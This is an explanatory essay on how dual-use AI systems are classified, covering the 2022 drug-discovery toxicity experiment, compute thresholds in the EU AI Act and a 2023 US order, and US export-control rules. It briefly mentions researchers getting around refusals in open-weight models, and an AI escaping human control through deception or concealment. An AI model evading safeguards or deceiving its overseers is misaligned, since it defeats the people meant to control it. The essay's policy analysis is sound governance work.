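# Classifying dual-use AI systems and recording the decisions: tests, records, release and access

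## What makes an AI system dual-use, and who decides

An AI system is dual-use when the same capability serves both legitimate civilian purposes and military or harmful ones. Software that designs medicines, finds flaws in computer code or recognises faces can be dual-use. A developer that judges its model dual-use may decline to publish it, or may offer it only to customers whose identity it has checked. A government may require a licence to export the model. In this field, classification means deciding to place a model or system in a category that carries such consequences.

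### The drug-discovery experiment of 2022

Every two years Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs a conference on new science that may affect the weapons treaties. It invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, to speak at one of these meetings about how AI for drug discovery might be misused. The company had software that proposed new molecules for medicines and avoided toxic ones. To prepare the talk, its staff made the software seek toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and new structures with higher predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors published the result in 2022. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports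 that they called it a "wake-up call" for their field and admitted they had never considered misuse before.

Nobody made any of the molecules. An October 2026 review of cancer drug design, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, therefore concludes that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect such a tool and how productive the search then is, but not whether any particular structure is toxic. This seems right. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) also describes the steps between a design and its use as a weapon. Someone who wants to do harm must still work out how to make the substance, obtain materials and equipment, produce enough of it and deploy it, and each step takes skill or resources. Determined groups sometimes complete every step. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, without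 help from AI.

How much to worry is still disputed. Within weeks of the experiment's publication, von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, dismissed the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons as an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough of them. This objection has some force, because new candidates add little for a person who cannot make existing ones. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, takes the experiment more seriously. Its expert group concluded in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that such models can, in some configurations, reduce the expertise a person needs to explore hazardous chemistry.

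Few would deny that the software was dual-use, because it was a civilian tool and the experiment exposed a use that was both military and harmful. Most AI systems are harder to classify, because their military uses and their harmful uses are not always the same.

### Two meanings of one word

Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace the term "dual-use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to stress that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Arms-control and export officials still use it in roughly that way, for technology with both civilian and military uses. EU export law does too, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. In wider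 debate, the term covers any technology made for a good or neutral purpose that someone else could use to cause harm, whether or not the use is military.

The wider meaning of dual use needs a limit. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) gives the example of kitchen knives, which are used in at least half of knife crimes but which nobody would think of regulating as a dual-use technology. It suggests requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of research on language software, instead defines dual use by intent, as the malicious reuse of work that its makers produced without harmful intent. The scale test is more useful to someone classifying a system, because a model's makers rarely know who will misuse it. Someone must still decide how large the potential harm has to be and what counts as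 demonstrating it.

Official usage has not settled on either meaning. The US export rules mention terrorism alongside military and weapons uses, so even the civil–military definition includes part of the other. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used "dual-use foundation models" to mean models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, public health or safety. Its examples included helping non-experts towards chemical or biological weapons, and finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) borrowed the order's wording because no standard definition existed. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that the EU's AI Act does not apply the term "dual-use" to AI models at all.

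The meanings of "dual-use" can differ widely. For example, a hospital's technicians could use a model that finds security flaws in software to repair their own network, while a criminal gang could use it to find the same flaws, exploit them and demand a ransom. The hospital is in danger whether or not a military cyber unit also wants the model, so an official who looked only for military uses would miss the main problem.

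An image-recognition model can present the reverse case, in which military use is harmless and civilian use does harm. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025), trace facial recognition from phones and online banking into police work and military equipment. An army that uses it to check its own staff at the gate puts it to military use without harming anyone. Righetti and Boulanin make the general point that military use is not necessarily misuse. A civilian authority that uses facial recognition to track peaceful critics does harm. British police use it to compare live footage of crowds with a list of suspects, which doesn't fit neatly into either the civilian or the military category.

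A system's use can also change over time. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of crisis-management technology, observes that a system that maps floods may later support border surveillance, and data, expertise and procurement routines can move with it. If every conceivable change of use counted, nearly all image analysis would be dual-use in a sense that called for control. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes a cut-off for a stronger label, "weaponization". A crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining before it can identify military targets falls below the cut-off, despite some latent military potential. That is sensible, but whether the retraining is substantial depends on who would do it and whether they have a copy of the model.

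### What the decision covers

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it by training it further, and the developer may never find out. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download. Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights on its own machines and provide access through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests over the internet and receive answers.

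The choice between an API and open weights largely determines which safeguards will work. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, checking who holds an account, and protecting the weights from theft. With an API, the developer can run filters, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. With open weights, nobody has to run the filters, and Campbell and colleagues cite work in which researchers got around the refusals built into such models. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is not reliable either. In their own experiments on chemical data, models still extrapolated into the region the researchers wanted to hide.

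A statement that a model is or is not dual-use is incomplete unless it specifies how people will get the model, because the same weights may be acceptable behind an API and too risky as a download. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists lost transparency and slower safety research among the drawbacks of withholding weights.

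Export controls can apply differently to different parts of an AI system, which Kolja Brockmann's guide for SIPRI divides into the learning algorithm, the training data, the trained model and the complete system. A basic algorithm has so many uses that it will usually fall outside the controls, even where the trained model is covered. Training data reveal more about a model's intended use as people select and label them for a purpose, and a model trained on data that an arms maker has curated for one weapon system is easier to classify than an off-the-shelf product. Software and information in the public domain are generally exempt, so an open release may take a model outside the export rules even though it gives up the most control over the model.

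In the chemistry case, the classification depends on which item is being classified. The company's generator resembled open-source software that anyone could already obtain, so restricting the generator alone would have achieved little. The sensitive items were an output (the list of molecules) and a research finding (the account of how the team had got it). In practice, people controlled the finding. Ekins recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later set of slides, that Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the paper before submission, and that the editor and reviewers cut details even after the authors had censored themselves. For the models, the authors recommended a public API, with code and data on request. A paper, a download and an online service need separate decisions because misusing each takes a different amount of work. In robotics, Righetti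 and Boulanin say, a theoretical paper is less "misuse ready" than a mature software package.

### Who decides

The developer usually decides first. It considers what people could do with the capability if it released the model in a given form, and whether the benefits justify the risk. Before release, it has nearly complete control and can withhold the model, remove functions, admit only approved users or widen access in stages. It loses most of that control once it publishes the weights. Others also have a say, partly because the developer has a commercial interest in the decision.

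An export authority checks whether an item matches an entry on a control list and, if not, where it is going, who will use it and for what. It can refuse a licence. Software exports are hard for it to detect because they don't pass a customs officer, and SIPRI's guide notes that enforcement has to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics. Some exporters do not realise that they are exporters. The authority's remit does not cover harm that a model causes within the country.

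An AI regulator handles that domestic harm by assessing whether a model, or a particular use of it, endangers people's health, safety or rights. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order a maker to restrict or withdraw one. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

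Defence and security agencies have two conflicting concerns: whether an adversary could use a system against them, and whether they could use it themselves. They have secret intelligence that nobody else in the process has, money to spend and, in some cases, formal powers. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US National Security Agency designates "covered frontier models" based on their advanced cyber capabilities. As buyers and funders, however, governments often want technology to be dual-use. The SIPRI paper on facial recognition describes states encouraging companies and universities to build systems that are dual-use "by design", and a July 2025 proposal to open the EU's next research programme to dual-use projects. A start-up that wins a grant with the help of the dual-use label may later have to apply for an export licence because of it.

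These bodies answer different questions, so they can reach different conclusions about the same model and all be right. Problems arise when it is unclear which of them should act. In 2024, CFG found no clear answer to whether the OPCW or an AI regulator would act first if a general-purpose model turned out to help with chemical weapons. It also doubted that the existing dual-use bodies had the expertise to judge such a model. The OPCW expert group has since suggested that companies selling AI tools for planning chemical synthesis verify users, screen out attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and test models for dangerous capabilities before deployment. All of this work falls to the developer, which also made the first judgement, so in practice much of the judgement returns to it.

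### Writing the decision down

The label "dual-use" alone is of little use to later readers, because several parties may decide whether it applies, the term has two meanings, and it might refer to any of half a dozen things. A governance decision record is a dated, signed document that states who decided what about a model or system, under which criteria, on what evidence and with what conditions. No common standard for such a document exists, and the name is used here for convenience. Organisations now assemble this information, if at all, from export paperwork, safety reports and internal memos.

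The most obvious use of a record is to keep decisions consistent. When a second team in the same company meets a similar model a year later, it can follow the earlier reasoning or explain why it departs from it. A record also makes someone accountable, because it shows what the signatory knew at the time. This matters more here than it would for a technical measurement because, as Righetti and Boulanin stress, weighing risk against benefit is partly subjective, and commercial developers, academics and the people whom misuse would hurt may weigh them differently. They want third parties to be able to see what motivated the conclusion. Full disclosure may be impossible where the evidence is itself hazardous, but a record can have a public part and a closed one, much as the chemistry paper's reviewers could examine details withheld from the published version.

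A classification depends on facts that change, such as who the customers are or whether equivalent software has become free to download. If the record names the facts that determined the classification, its owner can tell when the classification needs review.

The 2022 experiment also illustrates the last purpose, which is learning. Ekins later credited the paper with drawing more people into the discussion of dual use, but he also asked whether it should have been published. He now recommends weighing benefits and risks before such work begins. A written assessment from before the experiment would have let him compare what the company expected with what happened, which included a talk to the Australia Group of export-control officials, worldwide press coverage and a call from the FBI.

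## Choosing the test for classification

Whoever classifies a model must first decide which facts will determine its classification. Laws and proposals rely mainly on five tests: the purpose the developer intended, the computation used in training, the capability that evaluators measure, the size or type of the developer, and the end use. The tests that take the least effort can be applied early because they don't require a finished model, but for the same reason they reveal little about what the model can do.

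### Five tests compared

| Test | What the assessor must know | Earliest use | What it misses | What it catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The developer's aim, and design choices that bear it out | Before training | Harmful uses nobody planned | Harmless products for a military buyer, such as army payroll software |
| Training compute | Model size and amount of data, or chips and running time | Before training, from the plan | Small specialised models; gains from fine-tuning, tools or longer thinking time | Large models with no unusual ability in a dangerous field |
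| Measured capability | The model's results on relevant tests | Late in training, or after it | Abilities the tests do not cover or bring out | High scorers that add little to existing tools |
| Size or type of developer | Spending, ownership, line of business | Before any model exists | Small firms, and anyone who alters a downloaded model | A large developer's harmless models |
| End use | Who the customer is and what it will do | When there is a customer | False declarations, resale, anonymous downloads | Honest customers in a suspect sector or country |

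The intended-purpose test works best for a system with one job. The EU's AI Act uses it for "high-risk" systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a system can qualify as high-risk if its maker intends it to serve as a safety component of a product. But a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and the drug-discovery software of 2022 had an innocent purpose.

An end-use test can distinguish the hospital from the criminal gang, which a test of the model's properties cannot do. But it requires a customer to examine, and an open-weight release has none. Rules about use can also be very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that Texas House Bill 1709, read literally, might have required an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media to write an impact assessment. The bill, which legislators considered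 until March 2025, covered AI decisions that materially affect people's access to jobs and services.

Measured capability is the closest test to what the assessor cares about, because "dual-use" is a claim about capability. But evaluators need a trained model, suitable tests and people who can interpret the results, and a low score may only mean that the tests failed to elicit an ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if a dangerous result brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for one. The duty to test must therefore depend on something other than the result.

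### The American definition of 2023

The best-known official definition of a dual-use model mixed several of these tests. President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), printed in the Federal Register, in October of that year. A "dual-use foundation model" had to have all of the following features:

- Broad training data. A model that had learned only from protein sequences might fail here.
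- Self-supervision, in general. This means learning by predicting parts of the data, without labels that people have added.
- At least tens of billions of parameters, which for practical purposes are the model's weights.
- Usefulness across a wide range of contexts.
- A high level of performance at tasks that seriously endanger security, the national economy, or public health or safety. It was enough that someone could easily modify the model to perform at that level.

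The order's third example of such tasks, after help with weapons and automated cyberattacks, was escaping human control through deception or concealment. This could happen without a malicious user or any military use, so it fits neither of the usual meanings of "dual-use".

A model with dangerous capabilities met the definition even if its safeguards made it refuse every dangerous request. This seems right, because safeguards can fail or change while the weights stay the same, and they matter more for deciding who may have access than for classifying the model. The size requirement is harder to defend. Size is only a rough sign of danger, and the requirement would have excluded a small model that was good at one harmful task. The drug-discovery generator's narrow scope alone would have excluded it.

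The order based its reporting requirement on compute because nobody can observe dangerous performance in a model that does not exist yet. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Crossing a threshold required a report but did not prohibit anything. Both thresholds applied until the Secretary set others. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because a specialised model can be worrying at a modest size, although this was hard to reconcile with the order's definition, which required broad data.

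President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended its reporting duties, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct. The term remains in documents that adopted it, including the NTIA's 2024 report on open weights. A US export-control entry for model weights, published in January 2025, used the same figure of 10^26. The executive order of June 2026 has a different category, the covered frontier model, based on cyber capabilities. Anyone who records a model as a "dual-use foundation model" today should quote the definition they rely on, because no order in force defines the term.

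### The European presumption

The AI Act has no dual-use category for models, but its category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" covers many of the same risks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), makers of these models must address risks including weapons-related incidents and cyber offence, as well as loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

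*Article 51* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

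The presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider, the company responsible for the model. *Article 52*, in the same European Commission text, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider can learn this before training ends because developers allocate computing resources in advance, according to *Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, estimates that developers usually know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins.

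With its notification, the provider may argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines require this argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A developer would have a natural case if an expensive training run had gone badly and left its model much less capable than the leading models. If the Commission is not convinced, the model stays in the category.

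The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and market reach. Six months after a designation, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has detailed new reasons.

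Amendments adopted in 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the 10^25 presumption remains in force. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to models that companies never release to the public.

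### Calculating training compute

Part of the appeal of training compute is that anyone can estimate it from two numbers. The usual approximation is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which makes six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

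6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold and 36% of the general American one. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, but its developer would not have had to report it under the 2023 order's compute threshold.

The approximation is good enough for this purpose. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of nearly the same size, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. An outsider can also check a declared figure by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of peak, a cluster that size would take about 64 days to train the example model. A developer that declared this run but had kept the cluster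 busy for six months would need to explain the difference.

The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, and a "mixture of experts" model uses only a fraction of them. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters, its total would drop to 3.6 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds.

Now suppose someone fine-tunes the original model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, on 1 billion tokens of specialised text such as virology papers:

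6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21 operations

That adds less than 0.01% to the total compute, too little to be detected with any plausible compute threshold. Yet it may change what the model can do. Erben and colleagues report that this kind of later training can greatly improve specific abilities with little compute, and that the choice of technique may matter more than the amount of compute.

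### How proxies drift

Compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Using proxies is reasonable in principle. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the legal research institute LawAI, gives the example of a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Drivers can follow the limit, and police can enforce it, more easily than an instruction to drive safely, even though some driving above 55 is safe. The article also describes laws whose proxies stopped serving their purpose.

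The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 attached royalties to devices for copying digital music. Its drafters expected digital tape to take over and left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. MP3 players later copied music from hard drives, and a court found that the Act did not cover them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned putting nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed a missile that came down before completing an orbit.

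A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the compute used for the leading models grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so a threshold set at the frontier in 2023 would be roughly a hundred times below it by late 2026 and would catch a growing number of unremarkable models. The study's forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. Meanwhile, better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the models below the threshold also become more capable.

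Which drift matters more depends on what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues want to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator to examine properly, and they recommend raising the EU line to 10^26. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The argument for raising the line is weaker for dual-use classification, because a model that can help a novice make a nerve agent is just as dangerous when it is two years behind the leading models, unless defences have improved in the meantime.

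Compute has also become a poorer guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better the longer it works on a question, so part of its ability comes from computation after training. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 operations. Which compute to count is also disputed. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate artificial training data, but acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists generating such data among the activities that enhance a model's capabilities. CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* argues more broadly that compute thresholds risk locking in particular technologies and business models and may not reliably capture the true level of risk.

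### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company, rather than the model, the main trigger for regulation. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what such a developer would have to do, with possibilities ranging from public disclosure to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants.

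The case for classifying by company spending instead of by model rests partly on convenience. Leading companies change more slowly than leading models, and an official with no technical training can track their spending. Nobody has to decide whether a fine-tuned or recombined model counts as a new one. A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups.

A more substantial argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm from a careless developer and build its own system. An employee might sabotage the company's safety checks. Dozens of small models, each below a compute threshold, might be dangerous when they work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a lapse inside the firm can quickly make a safe product risky. A medicine rarely changes in that way after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve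 it as a product.

One objection is that companies would split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already have ways of looking through such arrangements, and that evasion would be conspicuous among so few firms. They find it harder to answer the concern that dangerous capabilities will spread to models well behind the frontier, from developers that spend far less. They think their scheme would still be necessary then, but they admit to having no very good answer for the models it leaves out. This gap is serious for dual-use classification because the company behind the 2022 chemistry experiment would not have come near the spending threshold, and neither would someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model.

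Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Their disagreement with Ball and Ramakrishnan is smaller than it looks, because they defend compute as a way of choosing what to examine, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a hybrid might be a sensible intermediate step. In one version, the rules would cover all of a developer's risky activities once it trained a single model with 10^26 operations, or with $100 million worth of compute. Large training runs are expensive, so compute and spending thresholds will often cover the same companies.

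Spending is a reasonable basis for deciding who must test their models, but it cannot be used to determine which models are dual-use, since the same company may make a harmless translation model and one that can break into computer networks.

### Screening cheaply and deciding carefully

The sensible way to combine the tests is to use easy ones to screen systems and a more demanding one to decide. No law prescribes the full procedure, but EU law includes part of it, since compute creates a presumption that evidence about capability can rebut.

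The screen should send a model for capability testing if its training compute exceeds a set threshold, its developer's spending exceeds a set threshold, its stated purpose is military, or its training included specialised data from a sensitive field. Any one of these criteria is enough, because each catches cases that the others miss. The results of the capability tests then determine whether the model is dual-use. The developer or an export authority considers end use last, when assessing a particular customer for a model already classified as dual-use.

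A model is worth testing when the chance that the tests prevent a harm, multiplied by the size of that harm, exceeds their cost. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, counted damage of more than $500 million as a critical harm. If a round of tests cost $1 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would be worth running whenever it had more than a 1 in 500 chance of preventing damage on that scale. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely for a given model. Still, this supports choosing models for testing with a screen that tolerates many false alarms, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary round of tests, while a miss may put weights online that nobody can recall. Regulators could not examine every model that such a screen caught, so developers would have to run the first round and report worrying results to the regulators.

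The screen will become less accurate over time, as any proxy does. LawAI recommends writing a rule's purpose into its text and reviewing the rule often, and Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing compute thresholds twice a year. It would also help to test a few randomly chosen models below the cutoff, and to lower the cutoff if any prove dangerous.

Under a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the 400-billion-parameter model would need testing. The version fine-tuned on virology papers would need testing again because of its data, even though fine-tuning added little compute. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it should do this fine-tuning itself and test the result before release, because anyone can do the same fine-tuning afterwards.

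## Classifying AI under export control law

Export authorities usually begin with lists of items, each described by its technical features, rather than with capability tests. A model may therefore match an entry because its maker adapted it for a weapon system, even if its capabilities are unremarkable, and a model that alarms its testers may match none. Many of the entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on common lists of military and dual-use items and then write them into their own laws. In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of military items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations.

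The exporter makes the first classification, by answering these questions in order:

1. What is leaving the country: software, technology, data, model weights or expert help?
2. Does it match an entry on the military list or, failing that, the dual-use list?
3. If no entry names it, is it software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, or technology "required" for one?
4. Is it exempt because it is public or is basic research?
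5. If the lists do not cover it, does its end use or end user bring it under a catch-all control?
6. If doubt remains, will the authority give a ruling?

### From the item to the list

Suppose a company trains an object-detection model, which finds and labels objects in images, on aerial images of roads, farms and towns. A foreign manufacturer then sends the company 20,000 images in which the manufacturer's staff have marked tanks, missile launchers and other military vehicles. The company corrects the labels, retrains the model on the images and prepares to send the manufacturer the images, corrected labels and retrained model.

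The company has to classify at least five items that may now leave the country: the detection algorithm, the original weights, the corrected images, the retrained weights, and advice on fitting the model to the manufacturer's equipment. The advice is included because export law treats technical assistance as a form of technology, so a video call can be an export. Wassenaar defines technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". SIPRI thinks this could conceivably include algorithms, training data and trained models, because the definition lists models, formulae and tables as examples of technical data. A trained model might also count as software, so a careful exporter checks both categories.

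The company looks at the military list first. Wassenaar's Munitions List has entries for software (ML21) and technology (ML22). It also includes equipment for recognising and tracking targets, if the equipment is specially designed for military use. If the manufacturer will install the retrained model in such equipment, ML21 probably covers the model. But the ability to recognise tanks does not by itself put a model on the list. A research institute that counts vehicles in commercial satellite photographs might order the same retraining and run the model on an ordinary computer. The company therefore needs to find out early what equipment the customer will use the model with.

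If no military entry fits, the company turns to the dual-use list. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, describes existing American controls on AI software as narrow and aimed at niche, closed-weight products. One that came close to this example was a temporary control that BIS placed in January 2020 on software for training a neural network to find objects in aerial and satellite imagery. It applied only to software with all of four features, including a graphical interface for picking out sample objects and a step that evened out the samples' scale, colour and rotation. The entry probably would not have covered the company's detector, which is a product of training and not a tool for it, but it might have covered the company's labelling and training software. Temporary entries like this lapse unless BIS renews them, so an exporter has to check which ones are in force on the day of export.

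### "Specially designed" and "required"

Many list entries cover software only through its connection with a listed item. An entry may describe the software itself, or it may extend to any software "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item, such as software that gives the item a controlled function. According to SIPRI, states interpret this phrase differently, some more strictly than others.

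The American definition has two stages. The first is broad and catches, among other things, software for use in or with a listed item. The second releases software that meets one of several conditions, for example that its developer made it for both listed and unlisted products, or as a general-purpose product with no particular use in mind. An exporter who relies on either of these conditions needs documents from the time of development to prove that it was met, and must keep them for five years. In the example, the company's original plans for a mapping product could release the general weights even if an army later bought them. The same argument would fail for the retrained weights because the manufacturer ordered the retraining.

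Technology has to pass a stricter test before a control applies. Information is "required" only if it is peculiarly responsible for the listed item reaching or exceeding its controlled performance, characteristics or functions. Instructions for cooling a targeting system's computer are useful to the system's maker but are not "required" in this sense.

SIPRI suggests applying these tests to AI by looking for evidence at each stage of development. The table does this for the example, assuming the manufacturer makes military targeting equipment.

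| Item | Evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection algorithm | Its wide range of civilian uses | Not "required" for any listed item |
| General weights | Unselected training images; plans that describe mapping customers | Not "specially designed" |
| Corrected images | The choice of vehicles and labels; the customer's instructions | Probably "required", if they give the equipment its ability to recognise targets |
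| Retrained weights | The order, the images and any tests on the customer's equipment | Probably "specially designed or modified" |
| Advice on installation | References to particular equipment | "Required" where it explains how to achieve the controlled function |

It is no defence that the retraining used little compute, because the legal tests concern purpose and function.

A general-purpose model offers much less evidence of this kind. It may recognise military vehicles only because they appeared among the billions of internet images it was trained on. Nobody selected those images for a weapon system, so the model is not "specially designed" for one, even if it would score highly in a capability test.

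### Exemptions, catch-all controls and rulings

Material in the public domain and basic scientific research are generally exempt. The detection algorithm is exempt if anyone can download it, and the general weights would be exempt too if the company had put them online without restrictions. The retrained weights are not public, because the company plans to send them to one customer. They are not basic research either, because Wassenaar limits that term to work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. A university that studied the same retraining could more easily claim the exemption for its paper than for a model built to a manufacturer's order.

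Suppose the customer is the research institute and no list entry applies. The company still has to consider catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items with a worrying end use or end user. SIPRI gives two standard grounds: an end use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, and a military end use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. National rules add others. Cremean notes that American items remain subject to end-use and end-user controls even if they are unlisted.

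A catch-all control generally depends on what the exporter knows or what the authority has told it, so the same weights may need a licence for one customer but not another. The company should therefore ask questions if the institute gives a drone factory as its delivery address or wants a version that runs on a small onboard processor.

BIS will classify an item on request and also gives advisory opinions on how its rules apply. It has published opinions on subjects including aircraft power units and cloud computing. But BIS took three months to answer an October 2008 request about cloud computing, and seven weeks to answer a later one. In its reply to the first request, BIS (2009) warned that any departure from the stated facts might change the answer. A ruling on the general detector would therefore be of little use for the retrained one.

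### The rise and removal of entry 4E091

In January 2025, BIS tried to control advanced AI models directly instead of through their connection with other listed items. It added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the dual-use list. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS classified weights as technology rather than software, which has the letter D.

The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open ones. The reasoning was that there is little point in requiring an export license for a model if a foreign user can download an equally good one. But this made the control depend on what other developers published, because each strong open release could exempt more closed models.

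The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger rule on chips and models (text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). The rule extended to models trained abroad on controlled American chips, and to altered versions of them, such as fine-tuned ones. Companies based in certain favoured countries could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met certain security guidelines. The rule also included a warning to cloud companies about foreign customers who trained a covered model on rented machines. If the customer exported the finished weights, the cloud company might have helped to break the law.

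The rule was never enforced in earnest. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, and BIS said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime. But the text stayed in the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General that November to determine whether the press release was itself a "rule" in the legal sense.

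Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a replacement rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. Exporters could not always tell which older requirements were still in force. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that companies headquartered in China still needed a licence to receive advanced chips at their foreign offices, a requirement dating from 2023.

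BIS formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) lists 4E091 among the parts of the Diffusion Rule that BIS rescinded. An interim final rule binds exporters at once, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. A closed model's weights no longer need a licence just because of the compute used to train it. They may still need one because of another list entry or a catch-all control, or because BIS has written to the developer, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. A company that classified a model between May 2025 and November 2026 should check whether its records treat 4E091 as binding.

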